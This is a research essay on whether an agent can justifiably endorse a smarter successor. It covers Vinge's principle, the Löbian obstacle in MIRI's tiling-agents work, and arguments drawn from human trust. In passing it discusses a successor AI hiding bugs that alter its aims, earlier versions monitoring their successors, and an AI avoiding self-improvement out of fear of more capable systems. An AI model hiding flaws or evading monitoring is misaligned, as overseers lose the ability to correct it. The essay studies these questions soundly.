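# Human Trust in More Capable Agents as a Model for Endorsing a Smarter Successor

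## Approving an agent whose moves you cannot predict

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. None of its programmers could have played at that level, and none of them knew in advance which moves it would make or how Kasparov would answer. In *Vingean reflection*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why they were still confident in it. They reasoned about how the program searched through trees of possible continuations, and so formed a justified but abstract belief that it was "trying to win" and would go about it effectively.

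An agent that builds a smarter agent, or turns itself into one, is in the programmers' position. ("Agent" here means anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a program or an organisation.) The new agent is called the successor because it will act in the first one's place. The first agent must decide whether to endorse the successor, which means letting it act when the first agent could still alter or replace it, and must do so without knowing in advance what the successor will do. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict minds smarter than their own. Since 2013 a small group of researchers has studied the problem using mathematical logic, mostly with self-improving AI in mind, and has found that the most obvious solution conflicts with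 a theorem. People already hand decisions to chess engines, doctors, courts and heirs without proving any theorem. Whether that everyday practice shows how to endorse a smarter successor is disputed, and the formal problem makes clear what the practice would have to achieve.

### Vinge's principle

If a spectator could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, she could play the predicted moves herself and do at least as well as Deep Blue. So if Deep Blue is the stronger player, she cannot have that ability. Nor can programmers foresee all the moves of a program they have made stronger than themselves, at least not unaided. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, generalises the point to all domains too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. An agent building a smarter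 one in a rich domain must therefore usually approve the design without knowing the smarter agent's exact actions, which is the form of Vinge's principle that matters here.

Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. It has so few positions that a patient child can learn to play it perfectly, and then even the most intelligent opponent can do no better than draw. Chess is rich, and running a company or a war is richer still. The principle also includes the word "usually" because many single moves are easy to predict, even when an observer can't predict all of them. For example, when a player in check has only one legal move, anyone can predict it.

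In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader objects that someone could in principle predict every move Deep Blue makes by carrying out its computation with pencil and paper. That is true, and it shows that the principle concerns agents with limited time. The person would need lifetimes to work through a single game, and would be running Deep Blue very slowly rather than foreseeing what it does.

Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for the state of mind of a spectator who, as she grows more confident of a chess program's strength, becomes surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. A limited reasoner's beliefs about how the game will end do not have to follow from her beliefs about the moves that lead there, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose the spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, perhaps 5 per cent to each of twenty if she has no idea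 which it will choose. A second player draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. Her forecast for the two players is identical on every turn, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random player. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she infers that the move has a merit she missed, but if the random player makes the same move, she infers a blunder. She draws different conclusions because she knows something about how each player selects its moves, and the move probabilities do not include that knowledge.

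A builder can therefore have grounds for approving a successor, but they have to come from general knowledge of this kind rather than from predicting what the successor would do in each situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a parent able to check this for all situations would already know the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. They contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification techniques might establish that a drone obeys its rules of engagement. A general running an entire war could use far more clever strategies that no one had listed beforehand, so verifying its behaviour would be an entirely different problem.

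The standard theory of rational choice does not help much here either. It tells an agent to pick the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. The textbook version assumes the agent can work out the consequences of each action without using any time or computing power, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor goes on to choose. In the abstract of *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the expected-utility framework fails to reflect Vinge's principle as it applies to the reasoner, so they turn to formal proof.

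### Approval by proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had worked out the proof-based approach two years earlier, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, still lists the paper as a 2013 draft and never issued a final version under that title. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, including in their goals, which approve further agents like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

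People make most decisions without proof, but there is a case for using it when approving a smarter successor. When people need extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software, they often use formal logical systems, and Soares and Fallenstein think an artificial agent might do the same before building an agent smarter than itself. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases without listing them, which is the kind of abstraction Vinge's principle requires.

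In the simplest set-up, a parent agent and its successor share a goal G and reason in the same formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic and a description of their environment. Each agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. Before building the successor and switching it on, the parent therefore needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will lead to G.

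It cannot get there one action at a time. The successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, as Yudkowsky puts the rule: the parent can reason about "every action a that the successor might take" but not about the particular action it will take on a given Tuesday. So the parent tries this:

1. The successor takes an action a only if it has found a proof in T that a leads to G.
2. So if the successor takes a, there is a proof in T that a leads to G.
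3. If there is a proof in T that a leads to G, then a does lead to G.
4. So whatever action the successor takes, it leads to G.

The parent can read the first line off the successor's design, and the second follows directly. The fourth is the conclusion the parent wanted. The argument depends on the third line, where the parent moves from "a proof exists" to "it is true". That line says that T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true, for sentences about actions and the goal. It seems the least questionable of the four, since the parent relies on T for every other decision it makes. Soares and Fallenstein give the reasoning behind it: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, and therefore its reasoning is sound.

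### Where Löb's theorem blocks the step

Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T", and T ⊢ φ for the fact that T proves φ. The third line is then a case of the formula □φ → φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for any system T of the relevant kind,

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

A proof system can prove the statement "if this system can prove φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic arguments in mathematics, concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

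The derivation is short. It uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) groups together as the Löb conditions. If T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable (the rule of necessitation). T knows that provable premises yield provable conclusions: from □(φ → χ) and □φ it can infer □χ (axiom K). And T proves □φ → □□φ (axiom 4). The last ingredient is a sentence that refers to itself. By a technique of Kurt Gödel's one can construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The argument then runs:

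1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. By construction T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). Necessitation and axiom K turn this into □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Axiom 4 supplies □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption, T proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and by necessitation it proves □ψ.
6. From the last two steps, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

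For the parent, φ is the sentence "a leads to G". By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove its third line for an action a only if it can already prove that a leads to G. It would therefore have to check the successor's options one by one, which it cannot do. The parent also needs the third line for every action open to the successor, including disastrous ones, and if T proved the line for all of them, T would also prove that every one of them leads to G. If the parent instead adopted the soundness of its own system as a new axiom, in a form that covers the new axiom as well, its system would be inconsistent and could prove any statement. The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent proof-based agent cannot prove its own system sound, and so cannot approve an equally strong successor in the obvious way.

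A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. The system T+1 consists of T plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom that if T proves φ, then φ is true. T+1 proves everything that T proves and also that T is sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness. A parent that reasons in T+1 can therefore complete all four lines for a successor that accepts only proofs in T. That successor can approve only an agent whose system is weaker than T. A founder that wants ten generations of descendants, the last of which uses T, has to start ten levels up, at T+10, because each generation's system is one level weaker than its parent's.

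The successor has to reject some arguments that its parent accepted, even though it was supposed to be the smarter one and may well be faster, with more memory and a better search for proofs. The supply of weaker systems need not run out, but that doesn't help much. A 2013 technical report by Fallenstein, listed by MIRI, presents an infinitely descending sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. But consistency is weaker than soundness and is enough only for some goals, and each successor still has a weaker theory than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they describe the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed.

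### How far the obstacle reaches

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) restates the problem without the successor story, which helps to show that it does not depend on that one set-up. He imagines a machine that may perform a certain action only after it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine cannot act on the report and has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. It cannot trust itself either. If it finds a short argument that an astronomically long proof of A exists, it must still write out the long proof before it may act.

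Weaver agrees that letting the machine act on "A is provable", just as it would on A, deals with the assistant and the long proof, but gives two cases that this leaves open. The machine might prove that for each number n it can prove A(n), and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for all n. No consistent system that includes standard arithmetic can always make this step, because it could then prove its own consistency. Or the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half, though either would be enough for it to act.

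Weaver's own remedy replaces truth with a weaker notion. A sentence is "assertible" if there is a perfect rational warrant for it, and his rules allow inferring "A is assertible" from A but not the reverse. A system with these rules added can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and Weaver shows that it is consistent if the original system is sound. A machine with permission to act on assertible sentences could then rely on its twin. But it cannot infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible, so whoever writes its rules has to decide beforehand that assertibility is good enough to act on.

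The problem extends beyond arithmetic to the few standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theory, computer science and philosophy mostly use to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that these logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and it builds two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

The literature is mixed on whether these problems extend to agents that reason with probabilities, as people do. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and later work has built on that. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* likewise finds it plausible that a reasoner whose estimates stay open to revision could trust itself where a proof system cannot. But Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly into early probabilistic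 logics. Both claims can be true, since one theorem may fail for probabilities while other paradoxes of self-reference survive in particular systems. Even so, the failure of a theorem that forbids trust does not by itself justify trust, and Armstrong did not offer a positive result.

The researchers who built the formalism did not intend it as a design for a real AI. According to the announcement of the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, its content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and the logic it uses fits most real environments badly. The defence is an analogy with chess. A description of how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but anyone who cannot give even that description is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited computing power. A critic in the discussion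 below the announcement argued that there are so many possible designs for AI that work on any single model will probably turn out irrelevant. The reply was that a definite formalism, even a wrong one, lets people say exactly what it cannot do. In the abstract that MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares similarly accept that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but proofs seemed to them the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

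Because the model is a toy, it supports only a narrow conclusion. The Löbian obstacle shows that a parent cannot endorse a successor by proving, from within the same system, that the successor's reasoning is sound. It does not show that a limited agent can never have good grounds to endorse a smarter one.

### Trust as not wanting to modify

A newer definition of trust, from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), does not require proof. It applies to two agents, or one agent at two moments, called the trustor and the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee when, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the trustee. In their account, a claim of trust only makes sense relative to a specific set of possible modifications. The paper also sketches some first theorems about when agents that maximise expected utility trust themselves in this sense.

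Soundness is a property of a reasoning system taken alone, namely that everything it proves is true, whereas trust in the new sense compares leaving an agent as it is with changing it. A trustor may expect the trustee, the agent it trusts, to fail three times in ten and still trust it, if every available change would make failure more likely. Conversely, a parent might have proved that its successor will reach the goal and still want to modify it, because a different successor would get there sooner. Since the trustor only has to compare how well things are likely to go with and without a change, it never has to infer that a statement is true from the existence of a proof, which is the step Löb's theorem blocks.

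But Vinge's principle still applies, and Demski and colleagues use it to test their own results. The trustor must be able to decide whether to trust the trustee by reasoning about the trustee's general properties, without predicting what it will do. If the trustor had already fixed every future choice, it would have no decisions left to entrust to another agent.

The definition requires little, so it applies widely. It covers an AI system and its later versions, humans who must decide whether to leave an AI system as it is, and an AI system that is content to let humans make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down. But the definition describes a preference without addressing whether that preference is wise. A trustor who has been taken in by a clever fraud, and therefore sees nothing to change, fully meets the definition. Trust also depends on which modifications the trustor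 can make. Someone who can change only Deep Blue's memorised openings, and sees no improvement to make there, trusts the program relative to that one choice, but we learn little from this about whether she would leave its search alone. Demski and colleagues are aware of at least the first limitation, since they ask when people can *justifiably* trust an AI system's decisions.

By this definition, people routinely trust agents they cannot predict. A patient stays with her surgeon when she could change to another. A chess player plays a move his engine suggests when he could overrule it, even though he does not understand the move. Neither knows what the other agent will do next, and neither has proved anything about how it reasons. What, then, are they doing when they endorse it?

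## The argument from human trust

No one has a complete theory of what the patient and the chess player are doing. But whatever it is, it isn't formal proof, and it works well enough for people to run hospitals and airlines on it. Several critics of the research on the Löbian obstacle have taken this as a sign that an artificial agent could endorse a smarter successor without proofs too. The strongest version of their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

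1. People endorse agents more capable than themselves, and their own future selves, without knowing what those agents will do.
2. They do so with some reliability: on the whole, the agents they endorse serve them better than a random choice would.
3. People are computable, meaning that a computer could in principle carry out whatever process in the brain leads to these decisions.
4. So there is a procedure, which a machine could run, for endorsing more capable agents with some reliability and without proving that their reasoning is sound.

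Every long plan depends on the planner's future self. A student who enrols in medical school relies on a later self who will know far more medicine and make choices she could not understand today. One commenter on the Löbian obstacle pointed out that an AI unable to trust its future self could not plan at all, since for all it knew it would do something crazy halfway through. Anyone who builds a capable AI must therefore deal with the problem, and the same solution might cover successors. The reply was that evolution produced humans without having to solve the obstacle, because an agent meets it only if its designers build it in the obvious way on the standard foundations of mathematics. That reply helps the argument as much as it hurts it, because if people never met the obstacle, at least one way of reasoning avoids it.

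The argument depends mostly on the premise about reliability. It is easy to write a program that endorses successors, since it could approve every one or decide by coin toss. Human trust is more interesting because people are selective. They prefer trained surgeons to faith healers, and they leave advisers whose advice turns out badly.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that people are not computable, because human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a machine can do. Most researchers in this debate assume they were wrong, but being computable would not make Löb's theorem apply to people's beliefs. The theorem applies to the set of sentences that a formal system proves, which includes every logical consequence of its axioms. A simulated person would run on exact rules, but her beliefs would not form such a set, because she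 would miss consequences of what she believed, hold some conflicting beliefs, and give up others when they led her astray.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff grant much of this in a footnote to their tiling paper. In the discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the work also conceded that people able to build a safe AI might solve the Löb problem as a side effect of other work. The reply to critics was that nobody had claimed an AI of human ability would need a solution to it.

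### Three conclusions

People use the argument from human trust to support conclusions of different strengths. The weakest is that there is some way to endorse a more capable agent. This follows from the premises without further assumptions, and it is enough to refute the claim that the Löbian obstacle rules out well-founded endorsement altogether.

A stronger conclusion is that the human way of endorsing is reliable enough for approving a smarter successor. This doesn't follow from the premise that it has some reliability. A way of choosing people that fails one time in twenty may be good enough for hiring a plumber but not for certifying an autopilot, so the premise needs to include a level of reliability that suits the purpose. That level must also hold when the gap in ability is much larger than the one between a surgeon and her patient. Nearly all of the evidence about human trust concerns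 trust in other humans, who differ in knowledge and skill but have the same kind of brain.

The third possible conclusion is that designers can learn from human trust how to build a machine that endorses successors well. This conclusion also requires the premise that someone can describe the procedure people use, or copy it without understanding it. That premise does not follow from the procedure being computable. People recognised faces easily for thousands of years, presumably by computable brain processes, but engineers needed decades to write programs that could do it.

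### Prediction and program analysis

In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on software verification, raised an objection of this kind to MIRI's research on whether probabilities could get round the Löbian obstacle. He thought the case for this work looked convincing only because it was so abstract. He said that people seem perfectly capable of predicting their own future behaviour, and that he had yet to see why AI should be different. He added that computer scientists routinely prove facts about what programs will do, although in theory the task is "undecidable".

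He had Rice's theorem in mind, which concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs zero. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has the property. Engineers only need to analyse particular programs, and Steinhardt sketched how a self-modifying AI could do the same when considering a new version of the component that chooses its actions. The AI divides all possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draws an arrow from one group to another whenever any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The resulting map includes every route the world could take, and possibly some it never would. If no route on the map leads to disaster, the new component is safe, and a computer can check every route because the map is finite. The method rejects some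 safe components, but Steinhardt thought this a minor drawback, since the AI can pick designs that are easy to analyse.

A commenter with experience in the field objected that undecidability does come up in practice. Researchers handle it by inventing programming languages in which it cannot arise, giving up on analysing all possible programs. That is compatible with what Steinhardt said. A more serious difficulty is that a simple design avoids the limits of Rice's theorem but not those of Löb's theorem. Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Löb's theorem blocks the parent's short argument for trusting a successor that shares its proof system, even when the successor's design is trivial.

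Program analysis also works by following a program's behaviour in some detail. For example, an engineer shows that a loop must end because a counter goes down on every pass. By Vinge's principle, a parent usually cannot follow a smarter successor that closely, still less the agents that the successor will design. It has to reason that the successor will reason correctly, and Löb's theorem applies to that kind of reasoning. Steinhardt also proposed that the AI accept only modifications that come with a proof of safety, and a defender of MIRI's work replied that the research had started from exactly this strategy. Program analysis consists of proofs, so even complete success there would not show that an agent can do without them.

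Steinhardt's example of human self-prediction avoids that problem, but people predict themselves with rules of thumb that often fail. For instance, they misjudge how they will act in a different emotional state. Steinhardt answered that people can still reason "at least somewhat reliably" about how they and others will behave. He did not think the distinction between rules of thumb and proofs settled the matter, because many of the logical obstacles also affect informal reasoning, and where they do not, researchers should want to know why.

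Paul Christiano, who had worked on the probabilistic approach with MIRI, replied that no one yet had a formal framework for thoughts like "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people reason that way successfully, they are doing something researchers do not understand. He accused Steinhardt of arguing that a problem is unimportant because humans can already solve it. Steinhardt agreed that this would be a bad argument but denied making it. He said that human reasoning looks so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorems that they seemed an odd place to begin. By then they agreed that a human way of endorsing exists and that no one could say how to build it, but they disagreed about where to look.

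### Better computers and better habits

In the discussion of the tiling paper, another commenter described two everyday kinds of self-improvement. In one, a forecaster works with a computer to predict the weather. If his brain and the computer are considered a single reasoner, that reasoner modifies itself when he makes a basic change to the computer because he expects better forecasts, and no Löbian trouble follows. In the other, people adopt new mental habits and convince themselves that the habits are an improvement. Some habits are narrow, such as avoiding a certain action when in a certain mood. Others go deeper, such as resolving to revise one's beliefs in particular circumstances by explicitly using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The commenter asked why a theory that predicts trouble for future AIs doesn't also predict trouble for these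 people.

The answer in the thread was that "self-modification" should mean deliberately editing one's own low-level algorithms, not changing one's diet in a way that happens to affect one's thinking. People cannot edit themselves this way. If they could read their own source code, they would be baffled rather than find a Löbian obstacle, because they do not know exactly when they will come to believe something. People can spot the obstacle in weak systems because those systems are well enough defined. Human mathematicians are stronger reasoners than the usual formal systems, but nobody knows how they work or what rewiring them would change.

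According to this answer, people have a way of improving themselves, but no one can say what it is. The answer also gives reason to doubt that the examples are close enough to the case of a successor. The forecaster changes his computer but still judges the forecasts himself, by the same standards as before, and can check them against the weather. The commenter saw this too, and suggested that Löbian problems arise only when an agent tries to show that one set of fundamental standards of reasoning is better than another. An agent can judge faster computers, better search methods and even better statistical techniques by the standards it already has.

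Changing a mental habit is closer to self-modification, because someone who learns to weigh evidence differently changes how she judges her conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. But the change is small, she keeps most of her other habits and can use them to notice if something goes wrong, and she can usually drop the new one. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt discussed how far such changes go in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of a meeting in October 2013. Yudkowsky proposed a ten-point scale with a bacterium at zero and a superintelligent machine at ten, and put humans at about two. Steinhardt at first disputed that humans modify themselves so little, but then accepted the figure for self-modification. He was more impressed by the brain's robustness, since almost none of its decisions come from a single place and it keeps working when it loses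 a part. Yudkowsky thought that the brain is robust mostly to the kinds of change that brains met during their evolution, and people have never had to survive edits to their own code. On his view, the forecaster and the student of Bayes' rule show that reasoners can improve themselves safely within limits that a self-modifying AI would exceed.

### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers tried to describe what people do when they trust a more capable agent, and to give a logical agent the same ability. Rogers starts from the difference between a logic and what its symbols refer to. A logic L consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. To use it, an agent also needs a "semantic map", which connects the symbols to things in its surroundings. Whether reasoning in L leads to true conclusions depends on this map, and the rules of L cannot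 guarantee that the map is a good one. For example, a chess program that doesn't account for castling may follow its rules of inference perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game.

Rogers compares this with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that pure logic cannot justify our expectations about the world. People reason anyway, on the assumption that their reasoning works. Rogers calls this assumption a metalogical belief because it is about the logic rather than a statement within it. The agent begins with less than full confidence in the belief and tests it against experience. When its conclusions fail, the agent can change the rules, the semantic map, or the strength of the belief. The belief applies to proofs in L no matter who finds them, so an agent that relies on its own proofs has the same reason to rely on a proof from a faster assistant. Rogers claims that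 this "immediately dissolves the Löbian Obstacle".

This is a plausible description of people. A mathematician who accepts a colleague's theorem does not first derive the soundness of arithmetic. But a critic in the discussion below the post argued that the proposal only moves the obstacle. Let L′ be the agent's logic together with its belief that L is sound. L′ is related to L as T+1 is to T, so each successor must again be weaker than the last. The agent can trust agents that use L alone, but not agents that share its belief in L, including itself. If the agent took as an axiom a belief in soundness that also covered that belief itself, the inconsistency would return.

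Rogers replied that the parent does not need to care what its assistant believes. If the assistant's job is to produce proofs in L, all that matters is that the proofs are valid, even if the assistant also holds contradictory beliefs. That is a good answer for an assistant that only finds proofs, but a successor also acts in the parent's place and will one day have to endorse a successor of its own. It will then need the belief that its parent relied on, and the parent has no grounds for trusting decisions that the successor bases on that belief.

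Rogers could still argue that the belief is uncertain and open to testing. In the critic's staircase the belief is an axiom, but an agent that holds it as an estimate, as people seem to, might not need a stronger system to justify it. Someone would then have to explain how the agent arrives at the estimate and how the estimate affects its actions. The critic asked several times for a sketch of an agent that would behave differently from the ones in the tiling paper. Rogers answered that the agent's reasoning does not change, but the demand that it prove its own soundness does. The post supports the conclusion that agents can trust without proof and gives a reasonable picture of how people do it, but it does not show how to build a machine that does.

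### Leaving the problem to a human-level AI

Designers may not need to know how to build such a machine, if an AI with human-like judgment can work out the rest. Christiano takes this view in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Suppose an agent A shares our values, estimates every quantity as well as we do, and is considering whether to build an agent B. One of the quantities A has to estimate is how good the world would be with B in it. A won't predictably overestimate or underestimate the value of B's existence, so it will give B the right weight in its decisions. It therefore needs no special rule permitting it to create successors. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to such an AI, and that their effort is better spent elsewhere.

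Christiano denies that people have a built-in trust in their own reasoning. They trust themselves, as far as they do, because they have observed that they are trustworthy. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgment much as it treats the views of wise peers, as evidence that may be strong but that new considerations can overturn. If I learn that I give some claim a probability of 49 per cent, and also learn that the claim is true, I change my mind. He applies the same reasoning to the self-referring sentences that cause trouble in logic, such as "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". Discovering that I assign it 49 per cent makes that opinion obsolete, because I then see that the sentence is true and start to believe it.

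Christiano considers the worry that the first AI might lack some pattern of reasoning that humans accept, regard it as an error, and build successors that reject it too. He doubts this would last, because an AI that wants to make accurate predictions will come to accept whatever patterns produce them. He thinks humans came to accept arithmetic and logic in a similar way.

Christiano also addresses the demand for very high confidence. He worries most about bugs that stay hidden, presumably because the new AI has a motive for hiding them. Such a bug would have to change the program's aims while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, and he expects few bugs to do that. Earlier versions of the system can also monitor their successors. A few large steps may be enough. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly fourteen, by which time the AI will have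 made much of its earlier design work obsolete. The AI can save up small changes until they total 30 per cent without losing much speed, because even just before the upgrade the old system runs at 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, of the speed it could have had. He therefore thinks that an AI has to get "tens" of changes right, rather than the billions that some defenders of proof have in mind.

Christiano's argument is the most developed case for relying on human-style judgment, but it assumes that A already shares our values, and getting an AI to do so is a large part of the safety problem. It also assumes that A reasons as well as people do in every area. An AI that is brilliant at computer science and mathematics but poor at judging people and institutions might take over most AI design well before that point, and it would have to approve successors without the judgment Christiano is counting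 on. Even if A's estimates are as good as ours, they could still be bad. If people systematically trust agents smarter than themselves too much without knowing it, A will have the same bias and won't notice it either. Christiano admits that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what it then knows.

An AI with human-like judgment might also decide against building B. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those produced by improving itself, and would probably avoid making them. His reasons are mostly the familiar ones for humans to fear a more capable AI, applied to an AI in the same position. He allows exceptions, such as an AI that fails to recognise the danger or one that has found out how to keep its successor's goals aligned with its own.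 A refusal would be consistent with Christiano's account, since A is supposed to weigh B on its merits and B may not be worth the risk. But the premise that people endorse more capable agents is based on cases where they did so, and those agents were mostly other people whose abilities were not far above their own. Many people would not endorse a machine that could outthink everyone. An AI that inherited human judgment would inherit that caution too, and would build B only if it thought its judgment good enough for a decision it might be unable to reverse.

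## The reply that human trust is too unreliable for long chains of successors

Benja Fallenstein grants much of the argument from human trust. In a 2013 exchange with Steinhardt, she said she would not expect ordinary human reasoning to run into Löb's theorem at all. She used the word "ordinary" only to exclude people who write out formal proofs in a fixed system and have a computer check them. But she denied that ordinary reasoning reaches the level of confidence a self-improving AI would need. Such an AI would rely on its judgment again and again, and a single bad decision could corrupt the aims of every later version. Yudkowsky made the same point to another critic, arguing that people do not make billions of changes to themselves in sequence, so their example cannot show that human-quality reasoning is good enough for an agent that does.

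Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his brain trying to become superintelligent while keeping his values. The copy would go through billions of mostly small changes, using careful but imperfect reasoning to decide which were safe. She expected that it would end up with very different values or stop working, unless it thought hard about how much confidence each change required, realised that ordinary reasoning could not provide it, and gave up on making a billion changes.

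Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, raised a similar case in an interview he published in 2013, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. He described a man, John Doe, who feels he could modify himself many times and keep his goals, given enough computing power and time to think. Fallenstein thought Doe was probably wrong. She said that if a human could do this, it would be by proving theorems and having a computer check the proofs.

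### Few changes, and shallow ones

Muehlhauser used his own life to show how little people change themselves. He had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he handled evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's reward system kept using the same learning algorithm. Fallenstein compared such changes with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, which evolution produced with a fairly small number of tweaks over about five million years. She expected a self-improving AI to change its own design much more deeply than that.

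People's values still drift. For example, an environmentalist may come to think environmentalism is misguided. But Fallenstein pointed out that people do not become "triangularists", who feel a moral duty to make every household tool triangular. Human values move within a narrow range because the brain's basic design stays fixed, and an agent that rewrote its design would lose that protection.

A commenter on the tiling paper drew the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that humanity, taken as one agent, has successfully modified itself an enormous number of times. Genes and culture have repeatedly changed how humans think, through simple search processes and without deep mathematics. This is good evidence that a lineage can survive a long series of changes and become more capable. But nobody in the lineage was trying to keep its aims fixed, and our aims now differ from those of our ape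 ancestors. The example also leaves out all the lineages that died out.

### How the risk adds up

If each step in a chain carries the same independent risk p of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99 per cent chance that a billion steps all go well, the risk per step can be no more than about one in 100 billion. Most people would gladly accept a 1 per cent risk when choosing a builder or a business partner, but at that risk per step, the chance of success falls to about one half after 69 steps.

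| Steps in the chain | Risk per step that leaves a 99% chance of success | Chance of success if each step carries a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 69 | 1 in 6,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | effectively none |

In the interview, Fallenstein described a risk of one in 100 billion per step as sufficient but "not really necessary". It is sufficient because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 1 per cent over a billion steps, whether or not the steps are independent. It isn't necessary because, when failures tend to occur together, each step can be much riskier without raising the overall chance of failure.

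Steinhardt had this second possibility in mind when he wrote that he would first try a martingale rather than mathematical logic. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example. If he starts with £1 and cannot borrow, his chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however long he plays. Suppose someone could give an AI a danger score that starts at 1, never goes below zero, does not rise on average with any rewrite, and must reach 100 before a disaster can happen. By the same mathematics, the risk of disaster would be at most 1 per cent, even over an endless series of rewrites.

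Steinhardt described such a process, in a passage Muehlhauser read to Fallenstein, as one that "somehow manages to correlate all of its failures with each other". As a simple example, suppose every version of an AI uses the same checking program to approve the next version. There is a 1 per cent chance that the program has a fatal flaw, and if it has no flaw, it never makes a mistake. Each of the billion approvals may then have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the chance that any of them is wrong is also only 1 per cent, because every error would come from the same flaw.

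Fallenstein replied that martingales allow more flexibility in how much risk each step may carry, and slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that an AI would still need extreme confidence in most of its rewrites. In one sense this is right. However the failures are correlated, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. To keep that product at 99 per cent over a billion steps, these conditional risks can average only about one in 100 billion. In the example of the checking program, the first approval might carry the entire 1 per cent risk and the later ones none. Correlation therefore leaves the required confidence as high as before but makes it easier to reach, since thoroughly examining one lasting component can replace a billion separate investigations.

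Someone still has to carry out that examination. The usual way to become very confident is to run an experiment with a large sample, but Fallenstein argued that no such experiment is possible here. It would have to test whether a rewrite that the AI considers early on will still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having those resources. The danger score has the same problem, because someone would have to show that it doesn't rise on average even when the rewrites come from designers far smarter than the score's inventor. Fallenstein concluded that formally verified proof is the only known way to be confident enough.

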